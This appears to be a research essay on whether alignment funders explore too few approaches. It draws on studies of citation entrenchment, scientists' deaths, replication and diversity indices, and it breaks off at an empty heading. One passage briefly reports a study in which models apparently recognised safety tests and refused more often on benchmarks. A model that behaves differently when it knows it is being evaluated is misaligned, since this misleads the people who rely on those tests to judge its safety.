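In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, Chu and Evans (2021) examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers published between 1960 and 2014 across 241 subjects. They measured a subject's size by the number of papers published in it each year.

Their explanation of entrenchment starts with overloaded readers. A reader who faces thousands of new papers a year, rather than a few dozen, can't judge each on its merits and instead places it by its relation to famous papers. Authors respond by presenting their work as an extension of a well-known paper and avoiding ideas that don't fit one. New ideas also compete for attention. An idea normally spreads when a few readers cite it and their own readers notice, but if too many arrive at once, none holds attention long enough to spread across the field.

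Chu and Evans derived six predictions. When a field publishes more papers in a year:

- a larger share of citations goes to the most-cited papers
- the list of most-cited papers changes less from year to year
- a new paper is less likely ever to join that list
- the papers that do join it no longer rise gradually
- a smaller share of new papers disrupts existing ideas instead of developing them
- a new paper is less likely to be highly disruptive.

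The data fitted all six. Electrical and electronic engineering illustrates the first:

| Papers published per year | Citations to the top 0.1% of papers | To the top 1% | To the bottom 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 10,000 | 1.5% | 8.6% | 43.7% |
| 50,000 | 3.5% | 11.9% | just over 20% |
| 100,000 | 5.7% | 16.7% | just over 20% |

The bottom half of papers lost its share before the field reached 50,000 papers a year. After that, the top 1 percent gained share mainly from the papers in between.

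The leading papers also became harder to displace. Across all subjects, the correlation between the rankings of the 50 most-cited papers from one year to the next rose from 0.25 in fields with 1,000 papers a year to 0.74 in fields with 100,000. In the largest fields, the most-cited papers received as many citations each year as the year before, while those just outside the top 1 percent received about 17 percent fewer each year. At that rate, their yearly citations would fall by about 60 percent in five years.

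The results on disruption are less secure. Chu and Evans classed 49 percent of papers as disruptive when a field published 1,000 papers a year, and 13 percent when it published 100,000. But the disruption index they used is disputed, and it could also fall if authors in large fields cite more papers.

Stable citations do not prove that a field has stopped advancing. The most-cited paper in molecular biology, published in 1976, describes a way to measure small quantities of protein and has ranked first every year since 1982. Chu and Evans accept that few people would call molecular biology stagnant. New ideas may also be replacing old ones within specialities too small to show up in the 241 subjects. The economist Joshua Graff Zivin told Axios, in *New ideas are struggling to emerge from the sea of science*, that researchers have not settled how to define a field or measure novelty.

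### Growth or age

All these findings are correlational, and fields usually grow as they age. A young field may try many directions, find a productive one and attract newcomers because of it. Its citations would then concentrate because the field had matured, and its leading ideas would have caused the growth. In the *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, Chu and Evans say they cannot rule out this explanation directly.

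After adjusting for subject and calendar year, a tenfold increase in papers was associated with a rise of 0.09 in the year-to-year correlation of the top 50, about the same as 15 years of ageing. The unadjusted figures imply a rise of roughly 0.25 for each tenfold increase, so the adjustment removes almost two-thirds of the apparent effect.

Chu and Evans also followed individual authors in electrical engineering. When the field was ten times larger, the same author's citations were about two percentage points more likely to go to a paper in the top 0.1 percent. So newcomers who learned the famous papers as students do not account for all of the change. But neither check shows what would happen if something outside the field, such as a new donor, made it grow.

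### When an eminent scientist dies

In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. The timing of a death usually has nothing to do with how the field is developing, so these deaths serve as a natural experiment that helps isolate the effect of losing a leading figure.

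Azoulay and colleagues used an algorithm to find papers on the same topic as each recent paper from the laboratory of an eminent scientist who had died, and treated each group of papers as a subfield. They compared 3,076 of these subfields with 31,142 similar ones whose eminent scientists were still alive, matching the scientists by age and the original papers by journal, year, number of authors and citations. Both sets of subfields followed similar trends until the death, so the death very probably caused the later differences.

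Papers by the dead scientist's former collaborators fell by 20.7 percent, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6 percent. Within five years, the increase had made up for the decline. Grants from the NIH followed the same pattern. The growth among non-collaborators was greatest for highly cited papers, as these figures, converted from the published coefficients, show:

| Papers by non-collaborators | Change after the death | 95 percent range |
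|---|---|---|
| All | +9% | 3% to 15% |
| Bottom quarter by citations | −3% | −9% to 4% |
| 75th to 95th percentile | +13% | 6% to 21% |
| 95th to 99th percentile | +26% | 15% to 39% |
| Top 1% | +38% | 17% to 61% |

Most of the new contributors had published little or nothing in the subfield before. They worked on its central questions but drew on newer research and on literature from outside it. They rarely overturned the subfield's established ideas.

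The star scientists' deaths changed who worked on what, but they did not clearly increase the total amount of good science. The newcomers published no more papers overall than before, so they must have given up work elsewhere. In a 2015 working paper, Azoulay and colleagues concluded that star scientists tend to hold on to their position "a bit too long". In the published version, they declined to draw policy conclusions, partly because a dominant figure may help a young field build on shared methods and assumptions.

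### Why outsiders stayed away

Only three of the 452 eminent scientists sat on an NIH review panel in the five years before they died, and only three edited a journal, so few seem to have been able to keep rivals out by blocking their grants and papers. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders were instead reluctant to challenge a leading figure. Consistent with this, papers by non-collaborators rose by 13 percent after the more highly cited scientists died, but by only 4 percent after the others died. Outsiders may also have stayed away because they expected the leading scientist to reach any important result first, which would be ordinary competition.

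Surviving collaborators may have acted as gatekeepers. In the subfields of the more highly cited scientists, papers by non-collaborators rose by 14 percent where few or none of the star's collaborators had recently served on NIH panels. Where more of them had served, these papers fell by about 7 percent, though the 95 percent range runs from a fall of 23 percent to a rise of 11 percent. The increase in non-collaborators' papers also seemed smaller where collaborators wrote many editorials or held much of the subfield's funding, and where the subfield's researchers mostly worked with one another.

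These comparisons all point the same way, but many of the differences could be due to chance. The comparisons are also correlational. The timing of a death is close to random, but subfields with well-connected collaborators may differ from others in many other ways that affect how attractive they are to outsiders.

### How chemists choose experiments

Scientists also have career reasons to stay close to established ideas. In *Choosing experiments to accelerate collective discovery*, Rzhetsky, Foster and colleagues (2015) represented biomedical chemistry as a network of molecules, with each discovery linking two of them. According to Nautilus' *Why Is Biomedical Research So Conservative?*, they drew on more than 2 million papers and almost 300,000 patents, covering over 30,000 molecules. Scientists concentrated on molecules that already had many links and on those near them in the network,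 and this preference grew stronger over three decades.

Rzhetsky and colleagues then used a supercomputer to compare the scientists' typical strategy with thousands of alternatives. As Ball explains in *Scientists are playing it too safe when choosing topics for investigation*, they counted how many experiments each strategy needed to find a given share of the links now known. The scientists' strategy worked well at the start of a field but became inefficient as the field matured. The best strategies involved taking more risks over time and looking for links between more distant molecules. Publishing failed experiments also sped up discovery.

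The simulation is probably a better guide to the direction of the problem than to its size. Rzhetsky and colleagues inferred scientists' choices from published findings, so they may have missed risky experiments that failed and were never published. Their measure also gives every link the same value. Ball points out that learning how a known drug works can be very useful without adding a link. The target network contains only links that somebody eventually found, so a strategy gets no credit for discoveries that real scientists never made.

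Rzhetsky and two of the same colleagues studied the rewards for risk in a companion paper, which UChicago Medicine describes in *Scientific research is conservative but could be accelerated, analysis finds* (2015). Scientists were six times more likely to repeat known links than to report new ones. Papers with new links received more citations on average, but their citation counts varied more. The researchers argue that the extra reward did not make up for the extra risk.

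A sensible career choice can hurt a field. Suppose a safe project always yields one good result, while a risky project has a 20 percent chance of yielding eight and otherwise yields none. Ten scientists with risky projects would together produce an average of 16 good results, compared with ten if they all chose safe projects, and there is only an 11 percent chance that all ten would fail. But each of them would face an 80 percent chance of having nothing to show when applying for the next job.

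Grant reviewers are probably not the only reason for this caution. Chemists' strategies look similar in papers and in patents, according to a talk summary from the Oxford Internet Institute. Companies pay for much of the research behind patents, so scientists who do not depend on grants seem to be cautious too. But some patents come from university laboratories, and companies may have their own reasons to avoid risk.

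### Replication in centralised communities

A wrong idea does more harm once it is entrenched, and a field may be slow to discover the error when the same few people keep checking the idea. *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results* (Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans, 2019) compared published claims that a drug raises or lowers a gene's activity with the results of automated experiments on thousands of drugs. It counted a claim as replicated if the automated experiments found an effect in the same direction, which would happen about half the time by chance.

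Their main analysis covered 2,493 claims that had support from several papers and clear results in the automated experiments. They called a community centralised if a few authors wrote a large share of the papers about a claim. The odds of replication in the most centralised communities were 0.36 times those in the least centralised ones. For example, if a claim from one of the least centralised communities had a 75 percent chance of replicating, a claim from one of the most centralised would have a 52 percent chance. Even claims supported by many papers were about as unreliable as claims from a single paper if a centralised community had produced all the papers.

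Pairs of papers that shared an author agreed about a drug's effect 99 percent of the time, compared with 89 percent for pairs from independent teams. Ten papers from one group of collaborators may therefore be much weaker evidence than ten papers from separate laboratories.

These results are correlational as well. Danchev and colleagues adjusted for how much a drug's effect varied between experimental conditions, but a weak claim could still lead to a centralised community. If outsiders tested the claim, found no effect and did not publish, only the original group would be left writing about it. The study also measured the concentration of authors, not of funding, so it does not show that a field with one large funder produces less reliable results.

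*Impact of network structure on collective learning* (Brackbill and Centola, 2020) describes an experiment with 16 competitions in which groups of data scientists tried to improve statistical models. The experimenters varied how efficiently information could spread within each group, and the groups with less efficient networks consistently found better solutions. This supports the simulations in which early results spread too fast, and the cause is clear because the experimenters controlled the networks. But a competition with a precise score is much simpler than a research field, where people often disagree about which solution is better.

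### Whether more funders would help

Funders entrench established ideas when they will not pay for a promising approach that researchers want to pursue, but another funder with different judgement can solve that problem. The research community also entrenches established ideas when readers overlook an approach, journals reject it, or young scientists avoid it because it will not get them a job. Adding funders does not by itself change this, because a researcher with a grant can still lack readers or a career.

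Most of these studies did not measure funding, so they cannot show how much of the entrenchment funders cause. The study of scientists' deaths comes closest to showing this. In about nine-tenths of the subfields of the more highly cited scientists, few or none of the scientist's collaborators sat on NIH funding panels, yet outsiders still published more there after the scientist died. Collaborators on panels therefore cannot be the main reason outsiders had stayed away. Reviewers with no personal connection to the scientist may still have favoured the scientist's approach, but the study could not detect this.

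Evidence on what scientists read suggests that the research community itself helps keep large fields on established ideas. *The speed of information propagation in the scientific network distorts biomedical research* reports that scientists combined known facts into new discoveries at a higher rate when those facts were already close together in the citation network. This finding is also correlational, and closely related facts may be both easier to combine and more likely to be close together in the network.

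More funders could make the community's part of the problem worse. If Chu and Evans are right, new money that mainly produces more papers will leave readers with less time for each one. They suggest that leading journals give more space to work outside the canon, and that universities reward fewer, deeper contributions. They also warn that limiting the number of papers without changing the rewards could lead authors to drop their more original work and keep the safe work.

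An existing funder can influence careers by changing what it rewards. Evans told UChicago Medicine that funding people instead of projects, as the Howard Hughes Medical Institute does, would let each scientist balance safe and risky work.

Funders and researchers reinforce each other's preference for established ideas. Funders recruit reviewers from the field, and those reviewers know its famous papers best. Approaches that win no grants produce few papers, so the next generation of reviewers rarely reads about them.

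## Whether evidence from science applies to alignment

The studies of Howard Hughes investigators, NIH panels and eminent scientists' deaths all come from biology and medicine, where researchers can expect their field to continue for decades. Alignment researchers may have only a few years before AI becomes far more capable. Some need expensive computing, and a mistaken result could do more harm than a wasted grant. Their funders also choose projects differently from the NIH. These differences don't all have the same implications for how to distribute funding, so the evidence is more useful for some decisions than for others.

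### How much time exploration needs

Suppose a known approach yields 0.3 units of progress a year. An untried one has a 20 percent chance of yielding 0.8 units a year and otherwise yields nothing, and one year of work reveals which. If T years remain, staying with the known approach produces 0.3T units. Trying the new approach first, and going back if it fails, produces on average

0.2 × 0.8T + 0.8 × 0.3(T − 1) = 0.4T − 0.24

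This is more than 0.3T only if more than 2.4 years remain, or more than 1.2 years if half a year is enough to find out. Counting from December 2026, those periods end in spring 2029 and early 2028, respectively.

Some forecasters expect less time than that. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), written for the AI Futures Project, forecasts a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. The term means that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. The update also gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. If useful alignment work ends at either point, even the half-year trial would probably not produce benefits in time.

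Their biggest piece of evidence is an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to. METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the group's model gave less than a 4 percent chance of the acceleration they now infer, so their forecast could easily change again. Other researchers expect a longer wait. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Ege Erdil gives about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

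A funder who is unsure between these forecasts should consider how much each choice would gain or lose under both, as well as which forecast is likelier. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that one year remains and a 40 percent chance that thirteen do. Trying the new approach first loses 0.14 units in the short case and gains 1.06 in the long one, for an average gain of 0.34. The gain in the long case is much larger than the loss in the short one because a discovery keeps producing benefits for many years.

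This assumes that a unit of progress is equally valuable in both cases. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, recommends weighing each scenario by its probability and by how much difference the work would make in that scenario. In the example, progress would have to matter about five times as much in the short-timelines case to reverse the result.

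If the funder will know in a year how much time is left, waiting is slightly better at these odds than having everyone try the new approach now. Postponing the trial loses only 0.1 units in the long case and avoids a loss of 0.14 in the short one.

### Trying several approaches at once

The case for waiting is weaker when a funder can try several approaches at once. A small team can test the untried approach while everyone else continues with the known one and switches only if the test succeeds. The table shows how many years must remain for a one-year trial to be worthwhile.

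| Chance that the untried approach works | Everyone joins the trial | One-twentieth of the field does |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.4 years | 1.07 years |
| 10% | 5.4 years | 1.22 years |
| 5% | 11.4 years | 1.52 years |

If it uses one-twentieth of the field's effort, the trial with a 20 percent chance of success breaks even within a month of ending. It loses only 0.007 units if one year remains, so there is little reason to wait. Four such trials of unrelated approaches would use a fifth of the field's effort and have a 59 percent chance of finding at least one that works, and they would break even if about 1.1 years remained.

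The calculation depends on the small trial being as informative as the large one, which may be false for an approach that needs a critical mass of people. It also depends on the whole field switching as soon as the result is known, and each month of delay adds about a month to the figures. Still, a short horizon is mainly an argument against moving everyone to an untried approach, which hardly anyone proposes.

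Short timelines are a stronger argument against waiting for the benefits of long-term awards, since the Howard Hughes investigators outperformed their peers only after four or five years. Someone who expects the decisive period to be 2027 can't rely on those benefits. But a funder can still let researchers change direction under a one-year grant.

### If AI does part of the research

Lifland and colleagues use METR's estimate to infer that progress at Anthropic is about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. If AI sped up alignment research by the same factor, a one-year trial would take seven months, and the break-even horizon for the whole field would fall from 2.4 to 1.4 years. But the same acceleration brings advanced AI closer, so exploration becomes easier only if AI speeds up alignment research more than it speeds up AI development.

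Theoretical research might benefit most. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* argues that frontier models can now make nontrivial theoretical progress, and that theorists have better ways to check their results than experimenters trying to raise a score.

AI could also finish work that people only begin. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that even a very incomplete research agenda could direct future AIs that do research towards an approach, and that without one, people would rely more on the AIs' own judgement about what to study. On this view, a theory has value even if nobody can complete it before advanced AI arrives.

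One reader replied that short timelines probably still make such research about ten times less useful, because deep theory takes time away from work on existing systems or policy. The factor of ten is a guess, but the objection is reasonable. An unfinished agenda helps only if AI systems can be trusted to continue it and people can check their work. A few people may also be enough to write down the main ideas of an approach, so the prospect of AI continuing the research is a better argument for keeping many approaches going than for funding any of them heavily.

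### Computing costs and grant size

Evidence that smaller grants achieve more per dollar mostly concerns researchers who already had laboratories and often university salaries. The costs of alignment projects vary much more. Resolution's grant has a base of $108 million and another $52 million that depends on its hiring and computing needs. Resolution plans to buy graphics processors for small and medium-sized experiments and access to AI models for partly automated reasoning, but it plans no large training runs. The organization also pays well above the norm for nonprofits and universities because it competes with AI companies for staff.

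At the other extreme, BlueDot Impact has made 1,276 grants averaging about $7,200. Resolution's grant would pay for about 22,000 grants of that size, but the two are not really alternatives, since BlueDot's grants also cover biosecurity, events and travel, and there are surely not 22,000 good alignment projects that each need $7,200. The UK's Alignment Project lies in between. Its first 60 grants average at most £450,000, based on the pool that the AI Security Institute reports.

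The best grant size depends on how much a project must spend before it produces any results. If returns grow with the square root of spending above that fixed cost, the best grant is twice the fixed cost. A theorist who needs $50,000 to get started should then receive $100,000, and an experiment that first needs $5 million of computing should receive $10 million. The case for many small grants therefore applies to theory that needs only salaries, and much less to work that depends on computing.

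A group of three theorists at $200,000 each would cost $600,000 a year, so $160 million could support about 67 such groups for four years. Resolution's plans suggest that theory may become more expensive. But even if each group spent as much on tokens as on salaries, the money would support 33 groups, and finding that many with good, distinct ideas would be harder than funding them.

A large grant can also pay for variety. Resolution, which received Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant, wants a portfolio of interacting research areas and will pass on a small part of its money to researchers elsewhere. Its main subject, rigorous theory, is not the most crowded in the field. The grant therefore increases the concentration of funding among recipients but may well reduce its concentration among research approaches.

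### What citations miss

Most studies of science funding measure success by papers and citations. Alignment research aims to prevent harm, and harms that are prevented can't be counted. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, points out that a misaligned system may do no harm, while an aligned one may cause harm by accident. A long period without a disaster would therefore be weak evidence that a particular research programme had worked.

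Citations show that other researchers found a paper useful, but not how much it contributed to alignment. A method that makes today's chatbots more helpful could attract thousands of citations and still fail on more capable systems. A convincing argument that a popular method cannot work might attract few citations, because researchers would stop writing about the method.

Funders cannot easily rely on safety tests to judge alignment research. Großmann describes an experiment in which models trained on texts about evaluation procedures refused harmful requests more often on safety benchmarks, possibly because they recognised the test. Großmann also cites evidence that optimising a stand-in for the real goal can at first improve true performance and then reduce it. If a funder rewarded citations or benchmark scores, its grantees could likewise raise those numbers without improving their research,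 and could even make it worse.

The evidence from science funding is therefore more useful for predicting how people behave, such as who applies for a grant or which proposals reviewers mark down, than for predicting which grants will make AI safer.

### When bold research can do harm

In most sciences, an unsuccessful project wastes its grant, so funders can tolerate many failures for one large success. Some alignment projects have a worse downside because they also make AI more capable. *A note about differential technological development* distinguishes research that many people can do in parallel from research in which each step depends on the last. Adding staff does little to speed up the sequential work. The note argues that even two units of alignment progress for each unit of capabilities progress can be a bad trade if the capabilities progress uses up time that the sequential work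 needs.

In the running example, a project that adds 0.1 units of alignment progress but brings advanced AI four months closer makes no net progress, because the known approach would have produced 0.1 units in those four months. This risk of speeding up AI counts against some untried approaches, but also against established ones such as training on human feedback, which helped turn language models into commercial products.

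Research can also give false reassurance. Suppose a risky grant is worth 1.5 units on average and a safe one is worth one unit. If the risky grant also has a 5 percent chance of persuading a company to rely on a method that doesn't work, it is still the better choice only if that mistake would do less than ten units of harm. A mistake that contributed to a catastrophe would do far more.

Most of that harm would come from relying on the result, so the first remedy is to check results carefully before anyone uses them. A small trial of an unusual idea is usually much less dangerous than deploying a system that relies on it. But alignment funders still have much more reason to care about the worst outcomes than funders of a field like basic chemistry do.

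### How alignment grantmakers choose

Funders award much alignment money without anything like an NIH review panel. In November 2025, Coefficient Giving's technical safety team had three grant investigators, who evaluated more than $140 million of grants that year. According to Manifund, BlueDot takes an average of five days to decide on its smallest grants, and the applications take about fifteen minutes to write. The GTR AI Safety Fund supports people at any career stage instead of set projects, and asks for a one- to three-page proposal. At the Survival and Flourishing Fund, approval from one of about forty people guarantees an applicant consideration in the next main round.

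These funders already fund people, decide quickly and let individuals act on their own judgement, as reformers of science funding recommend. The evidence that panels favour proposals nobody objects to therefore applies less to them. We don't know whether they choose more unusual projects, because nobody has run an experiment on alignment grantmakers like the one at the American medical school. A grantmaker deciding alone can dislike unfamiliar ideas as much as a panel does, and has no colleague to disagree.

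Researchers may find it harder to get a funder's attention than to get a fair review. In Manifund's list, the funders that accept general applications expect to give about $142 million in 2026, or 8 percent of the total. That figure excludes Coefficient Giving, which finds most of its grants through its own research, though it has open calls for certain kinds of work and invites founders to propose new organisations. Macroscopic does not respond to most proposals, and the OpenAI Foundation has no application route for AI safety work. A researcher with an unusual idea and no contacts has access to only a small part of the field's money.

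Competition for openly awarded alignment grants is stiff. One open round run under Manifund divided $1 million among 33 of 581 applications. A fund for research on corrigibility, an AI's acceptance of human correction, chose eight of more than 100 applicants in its first round and gave them a total of $132,000. The studies of reviewers and lotteries apply best to open competitions like these, and to the Alignment Project, which uses expert reviewers.

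### The published case for more diversity

Some researchers think the field has barely begun to look for solutions. AE Studio, a software company with an alignment research team, calls the space of plausible research directions "vast and largely unexplored". It looks for overlooked ideas, including those of theorists who lack engineers, and tests them by building prototypes. Shallow Review's *The "Neglected Approaches" Approach* estimates that about 15 full-time staff do this work. The same entry describes a search for methods that improve both alignment and capabilities. Companies would readily adopt such methods, but these methods are also the most likely to speed up AI.

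AE Studio has an obvious interest in funding for neglected approaches, and most of the many unexplored approaches may fail. Doubts about the existing methods strengthen its argument. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and helped develop training on human feedback, judges that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. As with independent funders, backing several approaches greatly improves the odds only if they are likely to fail for different reasons. Christiano, however, hopes that AI systems will find the solution themselves.

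Agent foundations researchers argue that funders judge their work by the wrong standards. *Agent foundations* contrasts the field with ordinary science, where a theory earns support by making correct predictions, and with mathematics, where a theorem need not describe anything real. The field is supposed to describe real agents, most of which do not exist yet. A proposal may therefore lack both the experiments a scientist would look for and the deep theorems a mathematician would expect.

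Critics reply that the lack of experiments in agent foundations is a serious defect, and compare the field to string theory, whose subject also can't be tested. The lack of experiments matters for the time calculation, which assumes that a year of work reveals whether an approach is any good. If nobody can tell after five years, a funder learns little from the trial and has no good way to decide when to expand or stop. Agent foundations would be a better investment if its researchers could name intermediate results that would change a sceptic's mind.

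Other critics object that the major funders share a focus on the risk of losing control of AI. They say that someone more worried about concentrated power or public opinion would build a very different portfolio. Großmann rejects the assumption, behind much alignment research, that the goal is to give each AI system the right properties. Individually aligned systems could still compete or interact in ways that harm society. Großmann wants technical alignment to complement political and institutional measures, not replace them.

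This criticism is plausible, but it is a stronger argument for more variety in AI safety as a whole than for untried alignment research. Funders have also given the issue some attention. In 2026, Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind and three other organisations offered up to $10 million, about half a percent of the year's expected AI safety funding, for research on systems of many interacting agents.

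### The published case for focus

Coefficient Giving makes the main case for expanding what already works. It encourages its strongest grantees to ask for larger budgets, including for computing and salaries, and expects to reject some good proposals so that it can concentrate on the grants it considers most important. It also argues that money given today is worth more than money given in two years, because organisations need time to hire and plan. If AI advances quickly, a new group may spend most of the remaining time becoming competent, while an experienced one could use more money immediately.

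Resolution also argues that much theoretical alignment research moves more slowly than work at AI companies. The companies have large teams, ample computing and quick feedback, while the research proceeds "at academic speed or in small nonprofits". Resolution wants a critical mass of researchers who communicate closely. This may well help them finish difficult work sooner, but close communication also lets one early judgement spread more easily through the whole group.

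These arguments have merit, although both organisations benefit if people accept them. Untried approaches need supervision and staff as well as money, and when a field has few experienced researchers, moving some of them to new approaches weakens the work they leave.

Even Coefficient Giving limits its focus. One of its teams plans for advanced AI within a few years, while the others spread their work across a range of timelines. It has also called for other funders to correct its blind spots, which fits poorly with a strategy of only scaling known methods.

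The disagreement depends heavily on how well the known methods will work on much more capable systems. In the running example, the untried approach yields 0.16 units a year on average, before anyone knows whether it works. If the known approach yields less than that, rather than the expected 0.3 units, it is better to try the new one first, however little time remains. Researchers who agree about when advanced AI will arrive can therefore reasonably favour focus if they expect current methods to carry over to more capable systems, or exploration if they expect those methods to fail.

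### How well each finding transfers

In the table, "strength" means how well the evidence supports the finding in its original setting. The judgements about whether a finding transfers to alignment assume that a funder keeps most of its money in approaches it already trusts and tries others on a small scale.

| Finding from science | Strength | Transfer to alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Generous long-term awards help exceptional scientists produce more highly cited work | Moderate; selection may explain part of it | Weak for the length of awards, since gains took four to five years; better for freedom to change direction |
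| A longer grant alone makes most scientists bolder | Weak; an experiment with imaginary grants found little effect | Uncertain, because few independent researchers have tenure |
| Larger grants often bring diminishing returns | Moderate; mostly observational, with varying thresholds | Good for theory that needs mainly salaries; poor for computing-heavy work |
| Reviewers give very novel proposals lower scores | Fairly strong, but they may be right to | Good for open calls with expert reviewers; unknown for grantmakers who decide alone |
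| Review scores predict the results of individual funded grants only weakly | Strong for citations | Probably good, but nobody has a reliable measure of results to check it |
| Partial lotteries can attract more applicants | Moderate; no good evidence on discoveries | Good for small grants with many applicants; poor for large or hazardous projects |
| Runners-up do better than proposals with one enthusiastic reviewer | Moderate; one study, of average citations | Close in subject, since it used AI papers; weak as a test of finding rare breakthroughs |
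| Larger fields concentrate attention on established papers | Strong as a correlation, weaker as a cause | Moderate; alignment is growing fast, but it is much younger |
| Outsiders bring new ideas after a leading scientist dies | Strong | Moderate; deference may exist in alignment too, but more funders would not necessarily reduce it |
| Claims from centralised research communities replicate less often | Moderate; correlational | Fairly good as a reason to pay independent teams to check safety claims |
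| Models favour putting some researchers on less promising approaches | Suggestive; depends on assumptions | Good for the principle of comparing marginal gains; poor for any exact percentage |

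## How a funder could measure under-exploration

An alignment funder can use its own records to assess whether it explores too little. Its staff can sort past grants by approach, measure how varied the grants are, and then look for good ideas that the funder turned down. Evidence from other sciences is less useful for this and cannot settle the question for a particular funder.

### Classifying the grants

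Before seeing any totals, staff should write a codebook that defines each approach and gives rules for borderline cases. Anyone who draws the categories afterwards can choose them to make the portfolio look more or less varied. Many grants cover several approaches, so the codebook should let staff split a grant between categories. Resolution's $160 million, for example, would dominate any single category it was assigned to.

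Two classifiers should then label every grant separately. They can be two people, or two language models from different developers, as in the study of conference papers by Silva and Oduro. The share of labels on which they agree can be misleading, because two classifiers who both use one label most of the time will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is how often they agree and pₑ is how often they would agree by chance. Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

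Silva and Oduro's two models agreed 85 percent of the time on each of two questions. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.83 for sorting papers into subject groups but only 0.46 for judging whether a paper's safety or ethics concern was more than a side issue. The models answered yes to the second question for most papers, so they would have agreed roughly 70 percent of the time by chance. Kappa can understate agreement when one label dominates, and another measure gave 0.79 for the same judgements. A low kappa is therefore a reason to read the disputed cases and tighten the definitions rather than discard the labels.

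One of the two researchers read the disputed cases and agreed with the main model on 96 of 131 labels. This check misses any paper that both models mislabeled in the same way, so a funder should also have someone read a random sample of the grants on which the classifiers agreed. The funder should then compute diversity separately with each classifier's labels. If the two results differ by more than diversity changed since last year, that change may not be real.

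### Three measures of diversity

*Diversity and network coherence as indicators of interdisciplinarity* (2009) separates diversity into variety (the number of categories), balance (how evenly they divide the total) and disparity (how much they differ from one another). The Herfindahl index reflects variety and balance. So does Shannon entropy:

E = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + pₙ ln pₙ)

where pᵢ is the share of money that goes to approach i. The effective number of approaches is then e to the power E. Entropy gives small shares more weight than the Herfindahl index does, so it is better for noticing that a minor approach has disappeared.

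Rao–Stirling diversity takes disparity into account as well. Each pair of approaches gets a distance d, from 0 if they are the same to 1 if they have nothing in common. Then

Δ = sum of dᵢⱼ pᵢ pⱼ over all i and j

Δ is the average distance between the approaches funded by two of the funder's dollars picked at random. The effective number is 1/(1 − Δ), which equals the Herfindahl version when every distance between different approaches is 1. *Patent Portfolio Analysis of Cities* (2016), which applies the measure to inventions, reports the argument that this conversion is useful because a portfolio that scores 2 is twice as diverse as one that scores 1, whereas doubling Δ does not mean doubling diversity.

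Suppose a funder has spent $10 million: $4 million on interpretability, $3 million on red-teaming, $2 million on alignment training and $1 million on agent foundations. The first three all involve experiments on neural networks, so staff put them 0.5 apart from one another. They put agent foundations 0.9 from each of the others. The calculations are:

- Herfindahl: H = 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.30, for an effective number of 3.33.
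- Entropy: E = 0.367 + 0.361 + 0.322 + 0.230 = 1.28, for an effective number of 3.60.
- Rao–Stirling: Δ = 2 × [0.5 × (0.12 + 0.08 + 0.06) + 0.9 × (0.04 + 0.03 + 0.02)] = 0.422, for an effective number of 1.73.

Suppose a classifier splits interpretability into two $2 million categories, one for tracing mechanisms and one for finding the concepts a model represents, with a distance of 0.1 between them. The table compares this relabelling with a real change, in which the funder keeps the original categories but moves $1 million from interpretability to agent foundations.

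| Portfolio | Herfindahl | Entropy | Rao–Stirling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.33 | 3.60 | 1.73 |
| Interpretability split in two | 4.55 | 4.75 | 1.75 |
| $1 million moved to agent foundations | 3.85 | 3.92 | 1.99 |

Relabelling raises the Herfindahl number more than twice as much as moving the money does, but it raises the Rao–Stirling number by about 1 percent, compared with 15 percent for moving the money. Other fields have the same problem, as *Interdisciplinarity as Diversity in Citation Patterns among Journals* (2018) notes that measured diversity also depends on how finely one divides medical subject headings or patent classes.

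The weakness of Rao–Stirling diversity is that somebody has to choose the distances. If staff put the three experimental approaches 0.8 apart instead of 0.5, the original portfolio scores 2.37 instead of 1.73. Staff could make the choice less arbitrary by listing the methods, models and theories that each approach uses. *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity* (2019) calculates similarity as the number of features two categories share, divided by the number of distinct features they have between them. If two approaches have four features each and share two, they have six distinct features, so their similarity is one third and their distance is two thirds. Someone still has to pick the features, so the score is most useful for comparing years with the distances held fixed.

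*Diversity and Interdisciplinarity* (2018) adds that the formula combines only two factors, a Herfindahl-type term and a distance term, so it cannot measure variety, balance and disparity separately. A higher score might come from a new approach or from a more even division among the old ones. Publishing each approach's share next to the score would show which had happened.

### Looking for missed opportunities

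A funder with a low diversity score may still have been right to decline the missing approaches. To find out, it needs evidence about the ideas it rejected or nearly rejected.

The most direct method is to follow rejected applicants. If many of them went on to do good work on the ideas they had proposed, the funder was probably too narrow. The main bias comes from the rejection itself, because an applicant without money may never test the idea. A lack of later success is therefore not evidence that the funder was right to reject the idea. Some outcomes are also impossible to trace. In the study of golden tickets, Wang audited a sample of rejected papers that had no citation record and usually could not tell whether they had ever appeared elsewhere.

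Records of rejected proposals are useful even without data on outcomes, because they show which kinds of proposals a funder turns down. *Promotional Language and the Adoption of Innovative Ideas in Science* (2024) examined successful and unsuccessful applications to the Novo Nordisk Foundation in Denmark and found no statistical link between a proposal's novelty and its chance of funding. The paper treats this as support for the view that funders favour conventional ideas, but the result fits a neutral funder at least as well, because a penalty for novelty would have produced a negative link.

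#### Comparing applicants at the funding line

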